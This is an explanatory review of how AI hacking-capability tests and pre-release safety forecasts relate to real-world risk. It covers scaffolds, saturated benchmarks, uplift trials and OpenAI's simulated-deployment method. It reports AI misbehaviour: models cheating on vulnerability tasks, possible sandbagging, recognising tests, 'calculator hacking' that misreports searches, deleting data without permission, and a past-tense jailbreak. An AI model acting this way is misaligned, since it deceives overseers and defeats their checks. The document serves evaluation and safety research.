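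Scaffolds make a large difference too. Mayoral-Vilches, Balassone and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence (CSI)*, ran one mid-range model in five scaffolds on 33 hacking tasks. It solved seven tasks in the worst scaffold and 15 in each of the two best. The worst had a $10 spending limit per run, so budget may explain part of the gap. In a minimal scaffold, the model solved only ten tasks, but these included two that it had failed in both of the best scaffolds. When the researchers ran four scaffolds side by side and let them share findings, the total rose to 19. With only 33 tasks, the rise from 15 to 19 could be luck, but the range from seven to 15 is a serious problem for anyone who tests with a single scaffold.

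*Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) tested how far an attacker could improve an open-weight model without outside help. The attacker was limited to eight hours on one high-end graphics chip, at a cost of less than $36. The model started with a 58% success rate on tasks from a competition for high-school students. The most effective method was to have the model rewrite its own prompt after each failure, which helped raise the rate above 80%. Fine-tuning the model, or training it further, on just 33 of its own successful attempts also improved its performance on tasks it had not seen.

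The gains were largest where the model could restart from a clean copy of the target. A live website that locks an account after a few wrong passwords doesn't allow that, but an attacker can practise on a copy of the same software first, so lockouts only partly solve the problem.

New tools can reveal differences between models that a developer's own tests missed. In August 2025 OpenAI reported that GPT-5 was about as good at hacking as its older model o3 and could not complete any of OpenAI's cyber-range scenarios unaided. It warned that these results were probably lower bounds. De Moor and Ziegler (2025) reported in *XBOW Unleashes GPT-5’s Hidden Hacking Power, Doubling Performance* that GPT-5 scored 79% on an internal benchmark when it ran on XBOW's platform, which supplies purpose-built hacking tools and a program that coordinates several agents. The previous best setup on the platform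 scored 55%. XBOW, which sells the platform, compared setups that used different models, so the figures don't show how much the tools improved GPT-5's performance.

XBOW's previous best setup combined Anthropic's Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5. In *Bluesky Thread*, Kellogg (2025) reads XBOW's chart as showing that Sonnet alone scored about 45% and Gemini alone about 32%. Testing either model alone would have understated what someone with access to both could do.

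Finally, a model can change while keeping its name. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reports that Mythos completed the range The Last Ones in three of ten runs. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer checkpoint, a later saved version of the same model, succeeded in six of ten. Ten runs each is too few to be sure of that difference, but the newer checkpoint also completed a second range, which no model had finished before. However, AISI also found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the suite.

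### When nearly every model passes

A result can also lose its value without any change in the model, because the test has saturated. How much a pass should change an official's mind depends on how often harmless models pass too:

odds of danger after a pass = odds before × (share of dangerous models that pass ÷ share of harmless models that pass).

The likelihood ratio for a pass is the share of dangerous models that pass a test divided by the share of harmless models that pass it. Here a "dangerous" model is one that could carry out the real attack, and a "pass" is a score high enough to cause alarm. Suppose, using invented figures, that 60% of dangerous models and 5% of harmless ones pass a new test. The ratio is 12, so an official who thought there was a 20% chance that a model was dangerous should raise that to 75% after a pass. If 99% of dangerous models and 95% of harmless ones pass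 two years later, the ratio is 1.04, and a pass should raise the same official's estimate from 20% to just under 21%.

A failure on the saturated test would still be informative, because it would lower the estimate to about 5%, but only about four models in 100 would fail.

A test result can go out of date in less than two years. CyberGym, the Berkeley benchmark of flaws in open-source code, appeared in June 2025, when the best systems scored about 20%. Mythos scored 83.1% in April 2026, and several companies have since claimed more than 90%, according to *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1*, by the security company depthfirst. Some of the remaining failures come from faults in the test, such as descriptions that don't match the flaw. depthfirst therefore argues that the difference between 90% and 95% may reflect tuning to the benchmark more than real skill.

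Private tests have had the same problem. Mythos completed the six longest tasks in AISI's suite on every attempt, even with the 2.5-million-token cap. AISI says that without the cap, success rates are too high to calculate a time horizon. The cap keeps scores low enough to compare models, but it therefore understates what every model can do.

Constantin (2026), in *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests*, quotes Stanford's AI Index on evaluations that were meant to last years but are "saturated in months". The security firm Armadin told reporters that its agents had beaten every public cyber benchmark within four weeks.

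Saturated benchmarks can mislead people about which models matter most. In early May 2026, Axios reported that GPT-5.5 had beaten Mythos on a range of capture-the-flag tasks and that the head start promised to defenders was disappearing. Epoch AI, a research group, later found that Mythos was much better than GPT-5.5 at developing exploits. Some early comparisons had used an older version of Mythos, and many of the benchmarks were too close to saturation to show the gap, which appeared on newer, harder tests.

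### Testing conditions in 2026

Testers could reduce many of these problems with enough time and access, but they often have little of either. Some outside testers now get days with a model before release instead of weeks, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. They often share one connection that limits how much they can use the model. This rules out the long runs that bring out the most ability, so independent testers are the most likely to underestimate a model. Companies grant access voluntarily, so testers "have to stay on their good side", Lawrence Chan, formerly of the testing organisation METR, told Axios.

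Testing a model after release is also difficult. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that when outsiders benchmarked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, the model's filters blocked some prompts and sent others to a weaker model. Some evaluators also held back their private test questions because Anthropic would keep the questions for 30 days. As in the RAND trial, the scores measure the model with its safeguards on.

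Computing costs are manageable for a single suite. At AISI's average of $10 a run, five attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,600. But testing more scaffolds or model versions multiplies that cost, and a realistic new test can cost far more to build than to run. EquiStamp, an evaluation company, received a request for a benchmark made of serious, unpublished flaws. Its chief executive, Chris Canal, told Axios that one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and that rival bidders include the Russian and North Korean governments. At those prices, 40 flaws, the number in CVE-Bench, would cost $2–4 million. One AI company suggested that its model could look for new flaws on the open internet, which is worrying given what AISI's agents did with internet access.

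Test results are becoming less reliable because models are cheating more often. Compagna (2026), of the security company Endor Labs, reported a record amount of cheating when Claude Fable 5 attempted 200 tasks that involved fixing real vulnerabilities.

A model that recognises a test can distort the result in either direction. It may assume that nobody can get hurt and take risks it would avoid on a real network, or it may hold back and score below its ability, which researchers call sandbagging. Goemans and colleagues thought in 2024 that models were very unlikely to be capable of sandbagging. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, says that the company's monitoring found no sandbagging. It also describes the model as among the most capable Anthropic has tested at completing covert side tasks without detection, so this finding is somewhat less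 reassuring than it would be for a model that is worse at avoiding detection.

### How much retesting can repair

Testing more often and with harder tests helps. The newer benchmarks showed the gap between Mythos and GPT-5.5, and a second round of testing showed that Mythos itself had improved. Anthropic added two harder cyber benchmarks when it assessed Claude Opus 5. AISI is building new ranges with active defences and trying to find the smallest budget that gives an informative result. Wei and colleagues suggest that testers should at least keep increasing the number of attempts and steps until scores stop rising, and show that they have done so.

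Some evaluators also want outsiders to test models during training. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, argues that a misaligned model could do harm inside the company developing it, well before release. Testing during training would give earlier warning, but the model would still be changing, so the finished version would need to be tested too.

Even with these measures, a model's failure on a test doesn't prove that it lacks the capability. Retesting shortens how long a result stays out of date, but attackers can still find a better method the week after the last test. Barnett and Thiergart would require developers to publish and justify the assumptions behind their tests, have outside experts review them, and stop development if the justification is inadequate. Since they also think many of these assumptions can't currently be justified, the full proposal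 would probably halt much of the work at the leading companies. The publication requirement would be useful even without the halt, because outsiders could see when an assumption had stopped being true.

A negative result can be enough for judging misuse risk if testers are better than attackers at bringing out a model's abilities, even if they don't find the limit of what it can do. Barnett and Thiergart accept that this is possible in principle if testers can fine-tune a model and remove its safeguards while the public gets only a monitored version. They doubt that current testing is good enough, especially when the attackers are states. Testers lose their advantage once a model's weights are released, and anyone with a copy can keep improving it after testing ends.

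## What a score omits about attackers, defences and damage

Frequent retesting can keep a score up to date, but even an accurate score covers only the hazard and part of the frequency in the risk arithmetic. In *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025), Lukošiūtė and Swanda of Cisco, which sells network equipment and security software, tried to set out the rest. They objected that many researchers were treating success on a hacking benchmark as direct evidence of risk.

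Lukošiūtė and Swanda had in mind a precedent from 2013, when researchers showed that tiny, calculated changes to an image could make a neural network misread it. By early 2025 other papers had cited that work more than 18,000 times, and some showed how the technique might fool a self-driving car or a malware detector. Yet Lukošiūtė and Swanda found a "striking absence" of documented cases in which criminals had used it to do harm. People who wanted to fool a vision system tended to use much simpler methods, such as wearing a mask.

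### Adoption and impact

In Lukošiūtė and Swanda's framework, a benchmark result helps to estimate how reliably a model can do a harmful task. How often attackers will use the model for that task also depends on whether it is worthwhile for them, and the framework includes four reasons why it might be.

The most obvious omission is cost. Profit-seeking criminals will probably adopt a tool that makes an existing operation much cheaper. The testing organisation METR estimated in 2024 that AI cost about a thirtieth as much as human labour on tasks that both could do. One debugging job took a skilled person over two hours, while a model did it with less than $2 of computing. At that price, some attacks that used to lose money might become profitable.

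Scale matters to governments as well as criminals. A spy agency may not care about saving on wages, but it would like to work on thousands of targets at once instead of the few dozen its staff can handle. Accessibility matters most to opportunists with little experience, who will use a tool only if it hides the technical details. When the paper appeared, hacking agents often needed a custom scaffold that took great skill to build, so most of these opportunists couldn't use them. The last factor is evasion, because attackers are more likely to switch to a tool if it gets past existing defences at least as well as their current methods do.

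Three more factors affect how much harm follows. The first is who the attackers are, since a tool does more damage if it appeals to people who are both highly capable and intent on causing a lot of harm. The second is novelty, because defenders may have no defence against an attack that was previously impossible. The third is whether the tool enables attacks by people who previously lacked the skill.

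This checklist is useful, but its factors overlap. A broader attacker base mostly means more frequent attacks, and it is hard to separate from accessibility, so an analyst who scored each factor and added the scores would count the same effect twice. The framework also has no weights, so two people could agree on every factor and still disagree about the overall risk.

A more serious gap is that none of the impact factors concerns the victim. The same stolen password does far more damage at a hospital than at a bakery, and it may do none at a firm that requires a second login step. The framework accounts for defences mainly through the attacker's hope of evading them. To estimate a loss, an official would also need to know what the targets stand to lose and how well they have protected themselves.

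### A hundred requests for help

Lukošiūtė and Swanda applied the framework to a kind of misuse that AI companies had already documented, in which attackers ask an ordinary chatbot for help with small technical jobs. They wrote 100 requests based on techniques in MITRE ATT&CK, each in two versions: an "intent" that revealed the purpose and a neutral "prompt" that didn't. For example, one intent was a request for help with code for HTML smuggling, a way of hiding a malicious file inside a web page. The matching prompt contained the same code and a question about why it wasn't saving to a file.

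A program marked the answers by looking for strings that a correct answer should contain or, for some requests, by running the model's script in an isolated container. The researchers gave the requests to three leading models of 2024, five times each. For comparison, they measured how often the models complied with 100 requests from CyberSecEval 2 and 40 hacking requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests.

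| Model | Complied: HarmBench | Complied: CyberSecEval | Complied: stated intent | Complied: neutral prompt | Correct: neutral prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8% | 50% | 64% | 93% | 55% |
| GPT-4 | 13% | 45% | 68% | 99% | 52% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 34% | 60% | 81% | 90% | 33% |

HarmBench requests are blunt. One asks for step-by-step instructions for hacking into people's online accounts. One model refused 92% of these requests and so may look safe, but it complied with 93% of the neutral prompts. It will therefore rarely refuse an attacker who leaves out the incriminating part of a request.

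Developers can't easily fix this by training models to refuse more, because legitimate users may make the same requests. One neutral prompt asks about searching part of a Linux system for passwords and keys, which a system administrator might do during a security check. A 93% compliance rate also doesn't mean that 93% of the responses helped with a crime, because some of the prompts are harmless without the hidden purpose.

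Lukošiūtė and Swanda judged the danger moderate, though the compliance and accuracy figures alone might have suggested it was serious. A chatbot that was right about half the time made attackers somewhat faster and helped them learn, but it didn't cut their costs much or let them attack many more victims at once. It lowered the skill barrier a little, though not enough for a complete novice to carry out a whole attack, and the researchers saw no reason to think it helped anyone evade defences. It would appeal to a wide range of attackers, including state-backed groups, but it sped up known techniques instead of creating new ones.

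The study supports little more than a rough judgement. It has no prompts on breaking into a system or moving from one machine to another, partly because the researchers chose techniques that a program could mark. String matching can also miss a correct answer that is worded unusually. Lukošiūtė and Swanda call their results preliminary for these reasons. They also recommend comparing models with the tools attackers already have, but didn't do so themselves. A search engine might have answered many of the same questions, in which case even "moderate" would be too high.

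The 2025 verdict is also out of date, though the checklist behind it has held up better. Lukošiūtė and Swanda said they would worry more about a much more accurate open-weight model that had lost its safety training, or about freely available tools that automated the later stages of a ransomware attack. The cheap agent runs that followed the RAND trial show that accessibility has clearly changed. There are also now records of attacks that AI agents largely ran themselves.

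### The case for testing anyway

One objection is that nobody can reliably predict which abilities attackers will use. An ability that seems impractical today may become practical after one change in technology, so researchers should test a wide range of abilities and treat the results as an early warning.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda discuss this objection and accept that every such framework is incomplete and that theirs has probably missed crucial factors. But they reply that researchers have limited time and need some way to choose what to work on. They still think research should be matched to real risks, and they take the objection to be about how to do that.

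Lukošiūtė and Swanda advise researchers to assess adoption and impact before building an evaluation, so that they don't waste effort on abilities nobody will use. This is good advice for expensive tests, such as a new cyber range or a trial with 150 people, but it is weaker for cheap ones. Someone who followed it strictly in 2025 could have put off testing autonomous hacking because agents were so hard to set up, and would then have had no earlier scores for comparison once agents became easy to use. It seems better to keep the cheap tests broad and use the framework to interpret their results and decide which expensive tests to fund.

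### Why better emails may not mean more phishing

Lukošiūtė and Swanda's best example is phishing, in which criminals pose as a trusted sender to trick people into giving up passwords or money. Language models could write persuasive phishing emails early on, and the task seems to meet all four conditions for adoption. It is cheap, easy to scale and open to beginners, and fluent text may get past spam filters. If the difficulty of writing emails had been limiting phishing, attacks should have jumped after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

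The figures available in early 2025 didn't show a rise in phishing complaints. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received 300,497 in 2022, according to Security Management's *U.S. Internet Crime Complaint Losses Reach Highest Point in Five Years*, and 298,878 in 2023.

The Anti-Phishing Working Group (APWG), an industry association, counts phishing websites and calls each one an attack. APWG's *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 4th Quarter 2023* (2024) lists 1,624,144 attacks in the first quarter of 2023, 1,286,208 in the second, 999,956 in the third and 1,077,501 in the fourth. The level was much the same a year later, with 932,923 attacks in the third quarter of 2024 (APWG, 2024).

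The loss of free internet domain names probably caused the fall in 2023. Phishers had relied for years on domains that a company called Freenom gave away. Freenom stopped giving them away in January 2023, and phishing on its domains died out around the middle of the year as phishers used up their stocks. Lukošiūtė and Swanda infer that email writing probably wasn't the bottleneck, since losing free domains had made such a difference.

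The evidence for that is a little weaker than they suggest. APWG attributed the fall to Freenom only "in part". Freenom domains had accounted for 14% of phishing attacks in past years, but attacks fell by 38% between the first and third quarters, so something else probably contributed. The same report also called 2023 the worst year for phishing on record, largely because of the first quarter, which came straight after ChatGPT's release. That could be cited as evidence that ChatGPT increased phishing, though a single quarter is too little to show it.

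Another reason to doubt that writing was the hard part is that a phisher also needs somewhere to host the fake site, a way past mail filters, and a way to turn stolen access into money without getting caught. APWG's *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026) describes a gang called Scripted Sparrow that sends companies fake invoices for executive coaching. The gang runs a vast network of mule accounts, which are bank accounts whose holders pass the stolen money along. An AI model can write the invoices, but the gang still needs these accounts to receive the payments.

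Phishers may not want better emails. Cormac Herley argued in 2012 that scammers deliberately make their messages implausible so that only the most gullible people reply, which saves them from wasting time on people who would back out later. Microsoft counted about 10.7 million attempts at business email compromise, in which the sender poses as a colleague or supplier, in the first quarter of 2026. Most were generic, low-effort messages, so many attackers were still not bothering to write well more than three years after ChatGPT appeared. Microsoft also found that one phishing service, Tycoon2FA, had only partly recovered its earlier capabilities despite switching to new hosting providers and domains, which again suggests that infrastructure constrains attackers.

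A simple model shows why this matters. Suppose every attack has to go through three stages, so that

attacks per month = the smallest of (writing capacity, domain capacity, cash-out capacity).

The table applies this to two invented gangs.

| Case | Writing | Domains | Cashing out | Attacks per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gang A now | 500 | 200 | 120 | 120 |
| Gang A, with ten times the writing | 5,000 | 200 | 120 | 120 |
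| Gang A, with twice the cash-out capacity as well | 5,000 | 200 | 240 | 200 |
| Gang B now, with few English speakers | 40 | 200 | 120 | 40 |
| Gang B, with ten times the writing | 400 | 200 | 120 | 120 |

Suppose a model lets phishing gangs write ten times as many emails. This changes nothing for a gang that could already write more emails than it could profit from, but it lets another gang triple its attacks. A test of how well the model writes phishing emails would give the same score in both cases, so an official needs to know how many gangs there are of each kind.

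The example may understate the danger of AI in two ways. Gang A could set the writers it no longer needs to recruiting money mules, which would raise the capacity that limits it. The example also counts attacks but not how much each one earns. Herley's argument depends on follow-up conversations taking a person's time. If a model can hold those conversations, scammers have less reason to screen out sceptical victims. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) notes that investment scammers often use AI to generate thousands of different conversations quickly.

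### The phishing figures since then

Later figures support Lukošiūtė and Swanda on the number of attacks, at least up to 2025, but don't clearly support them on the damage. The table combines the FBI's complaint figures with APWG's annual counts. The last two annual counts come from APWG (2026).

| Measure | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing attacks (APWG) | 4.99 million | 3.76 million | 3.8 million |
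| Phishing complaints (FBI) | 298,878 | 193,407 | 191,561 |
| Reported phishing losses (FBI) | $18.7 million | $70.0 million | $215.8 million |
| Average loss per complaint | $63 | $362 | $1,127 |

Complaints fell by over a third in two years, while reported losses rose more than elevenfold. The 2025 paper used only the number of complaints, which does not show the rise in losses.

Only 803 of the phishing complaints in 2025 mentioned AI, making up 0.4% of the complaints and about 5% of the losses. These figures don't establish that AI has made each attack more profitable. Victims often can't tell whether a model wrote the message, so the true share of complaints involving AI could be much higher.

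The FBI's figures may also have changed for reasons unrelated to crime. Phishing complaints from people aged 60 and over rose from 2,856 in 2023 to 48,064 in 2025, while the total fell. That seventeenfold rise looks more like a change in how the FBI collects or sorts complaints than in whom criminals target.

The 2026 figures give less support to the idea that nothing has happened. APWG counted 1,069,681 attacks in the second quarter, 10% more than in the first, and its total for June was the highest for any month since April 2023. But the quarterly total was lower than the 1,130,393 that APWG's *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 3rd Quarter 2025* gives for the second quarter of 2025, and both are far below the peak in early 2023.

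Another series rose much more. The Cybercrime Information Center's *Phishing Activity* statistics show 1,031,871 reports of phishing from May to July 2024 and 2,198,814, more than twice as many, in the same months of 2026. Several people can report the same attack, so the number of reports may exaggerate the rise. But the Center's separate count of attacks also rose, from about 617,000 in May–July 2024 to 1,028,332 in February–April 2026.

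None of these counts is a good measure of what language models do best. APWG counts a site as one attack even if phishers advertise it with thousands of customised links, so a model that wrote a personal email to every recipient would leave the count unchanged. APWG also tracks the number of distinct email subject lines, which comes closer to measuring writing. That number fell from 81,710 in the third quarter of 2025 to 35,583 in the first quarter of 2026, then rose to 83,951 in the second. APWG warns that some mail systems stop people from forwarding phishing emails to it, so these swings may partly reflect changes in which emails reach it.

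The counts are good evidence against the simple prediction that phishing would surge soon after 2022 because language models made messages easier to write, but they are weak evidence that the models have made no difference to phishing.

### Uplift compared with what?

One way to get closer to real risk is to measure uplift directly by giving people a harmful task, or a safe imitation of one, and comparing how well they do with and without a model. The result depends heavily on what "without" means. The comparison group should be able to use search engines, manuals and ordinary software, as Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, recommend. The researchers, all at MIT, express uplift as a ratio:

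uplift = performance with AI ÷ performance without AI.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 25 out of 100 novices manage a break-in with a model's help. If 10 out of 100 manage it with a search engine and free hacking tools, the uplift is 2.5. If the comparison group isn't allowed online and only 2 out of 100 succeed, the uplift is 12.5. The second result would be far more alarming, even though the model is the same.

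The user's skill matters just as much. An expert who already has a good vulnerability scanner may gain nothing from a model that greatly helps a beginner. Results from Meta's Llama 3 trial suggested such a difference between novices and experts, which a single average over both groups would have hidden.

If nobody succeeds without the model and somebody succeeds with it, the ratio is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a sign that the model has given people a new ability and recommend the highest level of scrutiny. That makes sense in a large trial, but in a small one the result could easily be chance. If each person has a 10% chance of succeeding unaided, a comparison group of ten has a 35% chance of having no successes.

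They also want a third group, in which the AI works alone. The RAND challenges illustrate how researchers can mistake the volunteers' limits for the model's when a trial lacks such a group.

Experiments of this kind are rare. Vaccaro and colleagues' January 2026 review lists nine public evaluations of how much language models help people with harmful tasks. Eight concern biological or chemical threats, and the ninth, Meta's trial, concerns hacking. Four of the nine don't give a sample size, one had eight people in each group, and only one released its data. Two found statistically significant uplift, both in Anthropic's tests on drafting plans to acquire biological weapons. Vaccaro and colleagues conclude that the evidence is "too sparse and methodologically inconsistent to inform policy with confidence". The RAND trial has since added evidence on hacking, but it is only one trial.

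Small trials are especially misleading when they find no effect, because they can easily miss a real one. Vaccaro and colleagues want researchers who report no uplift to show that any effect is smaller than a limit set in advance. Their example of an effect worth detecting is a fivefold improvement, which seems too high a threshold for hacking. If a model only doubles the success rate of attacks that criminals already make by the thousand, the number of break-ins also doubles.

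A good trial takes months, while new models come out much faster. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore suggest using past trials to work out how benchmark scores relate to uplift, and then estimating a new model's uplift from its scores. If this worked, it would supply much of the missing evidence connecting test scores to what users can do with a model. But the method needs many comparable trials, and there are only a few on hacking.

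### One model, two deployments

Even a perfect measure of uplift would apply to only one product, and companies now sell the same model as different products. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) states that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cyber security and biology. Organisations that do defensive security work or biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos.

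Anthropic had used a similar arrangement since June. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Fable 5 automatically passed riskier requests to less capable models. Mythos 5 ran with some safeguards lifted, but only a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers could use it. Someone who asked Fable 5 for help with an attack might therefore get an answer from a less capable model with different test scores.

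The safeguards also affect honest users. In September, Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 percentage points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a coding benchmark, although the two had identical weights. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) attributes the gap to Fable's cyber safeguards, which lost it points on tasks unrelated to cyber security. It also notes that every successful break in Anthropic's own attack tests ran on the fallback model. A score for "the model" is therefore ambiguous without a description of the product.

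In Lukošiūtė and Swanda's framework, Fable and Mythos differ most in accessibility and in who is likely to use them. It isn't obvious which is the greater risk. Suppose, for illustration, that Fable has 20 million users and 100 of them want to carry out serious attacks. If the safeguards stop 95, five get the help they want. Suppose also that 2,000 organisations have Mythos, and criminals steal login details from two of them. Fable then has more successful misusers, but each criminal with Mythos faces fewer restrictions. If each criminal with Mythos does five times as much damage as each successful misuser of Fable, misuse of Mythos causes twice as much harm in total.

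To judge whether Fable or Mythos is riskier, an official would need to know how often people get around Fable's safeguards and how well Mythos customers protect their accounts. Tests of the underlying model can't measure either. They are a much better guide to how carefully Anthropic should guard the weights, because both products use the same model and anyone who stole the weights could run it without the safeguards.

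## How well tests before release predict behaviour after it

To find out whether a test has predictive validity, researchers have to make a forecast from it and compare the forecast with what happens after release. They need to fix the forecast before they see the outcome, because anyone who already knows the outcome can find a test that seems to have predicted it. They also need to measure the outcome using the same definitions as the forecast, and to compare the forecast's accuracy with that of a simple baseline. A weather model that is often right is still useless if it does no better than always predicting that tomorrow's weather will be like today's.

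### The evaluation gap

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that a model's performance on tests before release "does not reliably predict real-world utility or risk", a problem it calls the "evaluation gap". Experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international bodies advised on the report.

Flaws in a test can inflate a model's score. Multiple-choice questions, for instance, can let a model reach the right answer by a shortcut. Benchmark scores can also miss unsafe behaviour. In one study, language models trained to sound warmer became 10–30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, but their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models. In another, models that did well on benchmarks still gave some unsafe or ambiguous answers across more than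 300,000 real medical interactions. There is also evidence that testers can't anticipate every way a model will fail. Putting a harmful request into the past tense, for example, can be enough to get round a model's safety training.

The warmth study is the most worrying for anyone who relies on test scores, because the benchmarks didn't separate the reliable models from the unreliable ones. The medical finding means less without an error rate, since even a very good model would make some mistakes in 300,000 interactions. These results show that behaviour after release can differ from test results, but not how far off a forecast based on a test would typically be.

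### Replaying conversations with a new model

OpenAI has tried to measure how well tests before release predict its own models' behaviour afterwards. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, start with real ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed. They cut each one off after a message from the user and have an unreleased model write the next reply. Another model checks the reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven are types of content that OpenAI forbids, such as hate or help with violent crime, and most of the other nine are forms of dishonesty, such as claiming to have finished a task. The share of replies with a given fault is the forecast of how often it will occur after release. Once the new model is released, the same checker looks for the same faults in real conversations with it.

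The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026: GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The researchers made 60 forecasts in all for the last three. Hateful content is a typical example, appearing in about 18 of every 100,000 replies from GPT-5.2. The simulation predicted 25 for GPT-5.4, and the actual figure was 39. The forecast correctly showed an increase but was too low by a factor of about 1.6.

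The researchers compared the simulation with two baselines. The first was a forecast that every rate would stay the same as in the previous release. The second was OpenAI's existing "challenging prompts" test, made of real prompts on which earlier models had misbehaved. This test covers only nine of the 20 categories and deliberately overrepresents difficult cases. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with that model, warns that the test's error rates are "not representative of average production traffic".

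### How good the forecasts were

The simulation was good at predicting whether a misbehaviour would become more or less common. Across the nine shared categories, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%), and the challenging prompts did so in seven (54%).

That comparison somewhat overstates the simulation's advantage. Nobody knows before release which rates will change by a factor of 1.5, and across all 27 cases the simulation was right in 20 and the challenging prompts in 16. Three of the prompts' six misses in the 13 cases were also in one category, extremism. No model failed any of the extremism prompts, so they didn't predict a direction of change, and the researchers counted that as wrong. Without extremism, the simulation's lead shrinks to nine out of ten against seven out of ten. Still,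 the prompts' inability to register any change in extremism is a real weakness.

Across all 60 forecasts, the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. A high correlation is easy to get here because some misbehaviours are hundreds of times more common than others, so any sensible forecast will put the common and rare ones roughly in order. The published rates for GPT-5.4 give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for the forecast that rates would not change.

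A more careful comparison also didn't show that the simulation predicted better than assuming no change. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average error was no lower on the measure the researchers had chosen in advance. It did better in eight of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and worse in six of the other nine.

The researchers fixed only the GPT-5.4 forecasts before seeing the results. They registered a first set on 6 March 2026, before the release. They then improved the simulation and registered a second set on 20 April, after the release but before looking at the outcomes. After looking, they found two mistakes. One had made the challenging prompts seem less accurate than they were, and the other had favoured the simulation over "no change".

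For each comparison, the table shows the p-value, which is roughly the chance of a result this favourable if the simulation were no better than the baseline. Researchers usually look for a value below 0.05.

| Version of the GPT-5.4 forecasts | Compared with "no change" | Compared with challenging prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| 20 April, after release but before seeing outcomes | 0.20 | 0.006 |
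| Corrected after seeing outcomes | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The March forecasts, the only ones made entirely before release, didn't clearly beat either baseline. Williams and colleagues caution against treating the final 0.047 as confirmation, because they had seen the outcomes by then. To their credit, they published all three versions and corrected an error that had favoured their own method. The simulation probably forecasts ordinary misbehaviour better than challenging prompts do, but the evidence comes from one company and a few closely related models.

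The simulation's largest error was on "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. GPT-5.2's rate had been 11, so a forecast of no change would have been off by a factor of only about three.

Calculator hacking is also the best evidence that the method can find new problems, though this is a single retrospective success on a fairly common fault. The behaviour first appeared with GPT-5.1. When the researchers later ran their automated search on a simulation of that release, they found that the search would have caught the problem in advance.

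### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because the replay differs from the real product, or because people's conversations change once the new model is released. To separate the two causes, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. This kept the model and the conversations the same as in real use, so any remaining difference had to come from the replay.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 and says that the largest errors can be roughly ten times bigger. The replay used to simulate deployment caused most of the largest errors, including the one on calculator hacking. With a perfect replay, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect that the main problem with the replay was software, since fixed, that generated replies differently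 from the live product.

The fix seems to have helped. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), replays of GPT-5.5 came within a median factor of 1.2 of its real rates for forbidden content and 1.5 for dishonesty and similar faults. But the fix changed the simulation so much that OpenAI could no longer fairly compare the forecasts it had published for GPT-5.5 with what happened. The company says it will make such checks a priority. Running the old version alongside the new one for a single release would solve the problem.

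Rates would be hard to predict even with a perfect replay, because they change after release. In the median category, the rate varied more during a single release than between successive releases. OpenAI changes its instructions to a model after launch, and users' habits change too, so the rate for GPT-5.2 depends partly on the week in which it is measured.

Agents are harder to replay because they act on things outside the conversation. A coding agent may make hundreds of calls to tools that read files, change them or contact other machines. The researchers avoided the risks of testing on live systems by having another model imitate the tools' responses. That model had access to a copy of the code as it stood at the time and a database of past responses. They tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. A model asked to tell real sessions from simulated ones, shown in pairs,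 chose the wrong one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

Some evidence suggests that forecasts work for agents too. Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI predicted from simulated coding sessions that its Sol version would do seriously unwanted things, such as deleting data without permission, more often than GPT-5.5. Monitoring of the model's use by OpenAI's own staff found an increase of similar size. However, some of the sessions replayed in the simulation came from staff who were already using a near-final version of Sol, so this was not purely a forecast. For GPT-6 Astra, a simulation on more than 54,000 internal tasks produced about 53% fewer serious flags than for Sol. OpenAI cautions that this is not a direct measure of safety outside the company, where people use the model differently.

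### Can the model tell that it is a test?

Replayed conversations have a clearer advantage over conventional tests in realism. Models may behave differently when they recognise a test, and the researchers measured how easily GPT-5.2 could recognise one. They gave complete records of the model's work to a separate copy of it and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. The copy labelled at least 98.9% of the records from conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of those from real conversations and 5.1% of those from replayed ones.

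The format often made the tests recognisable, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file called "solution.py". None of the conventional tests in the comparison involved hacking, but an instruction to find a hidden string is probably just as easy to recognise.

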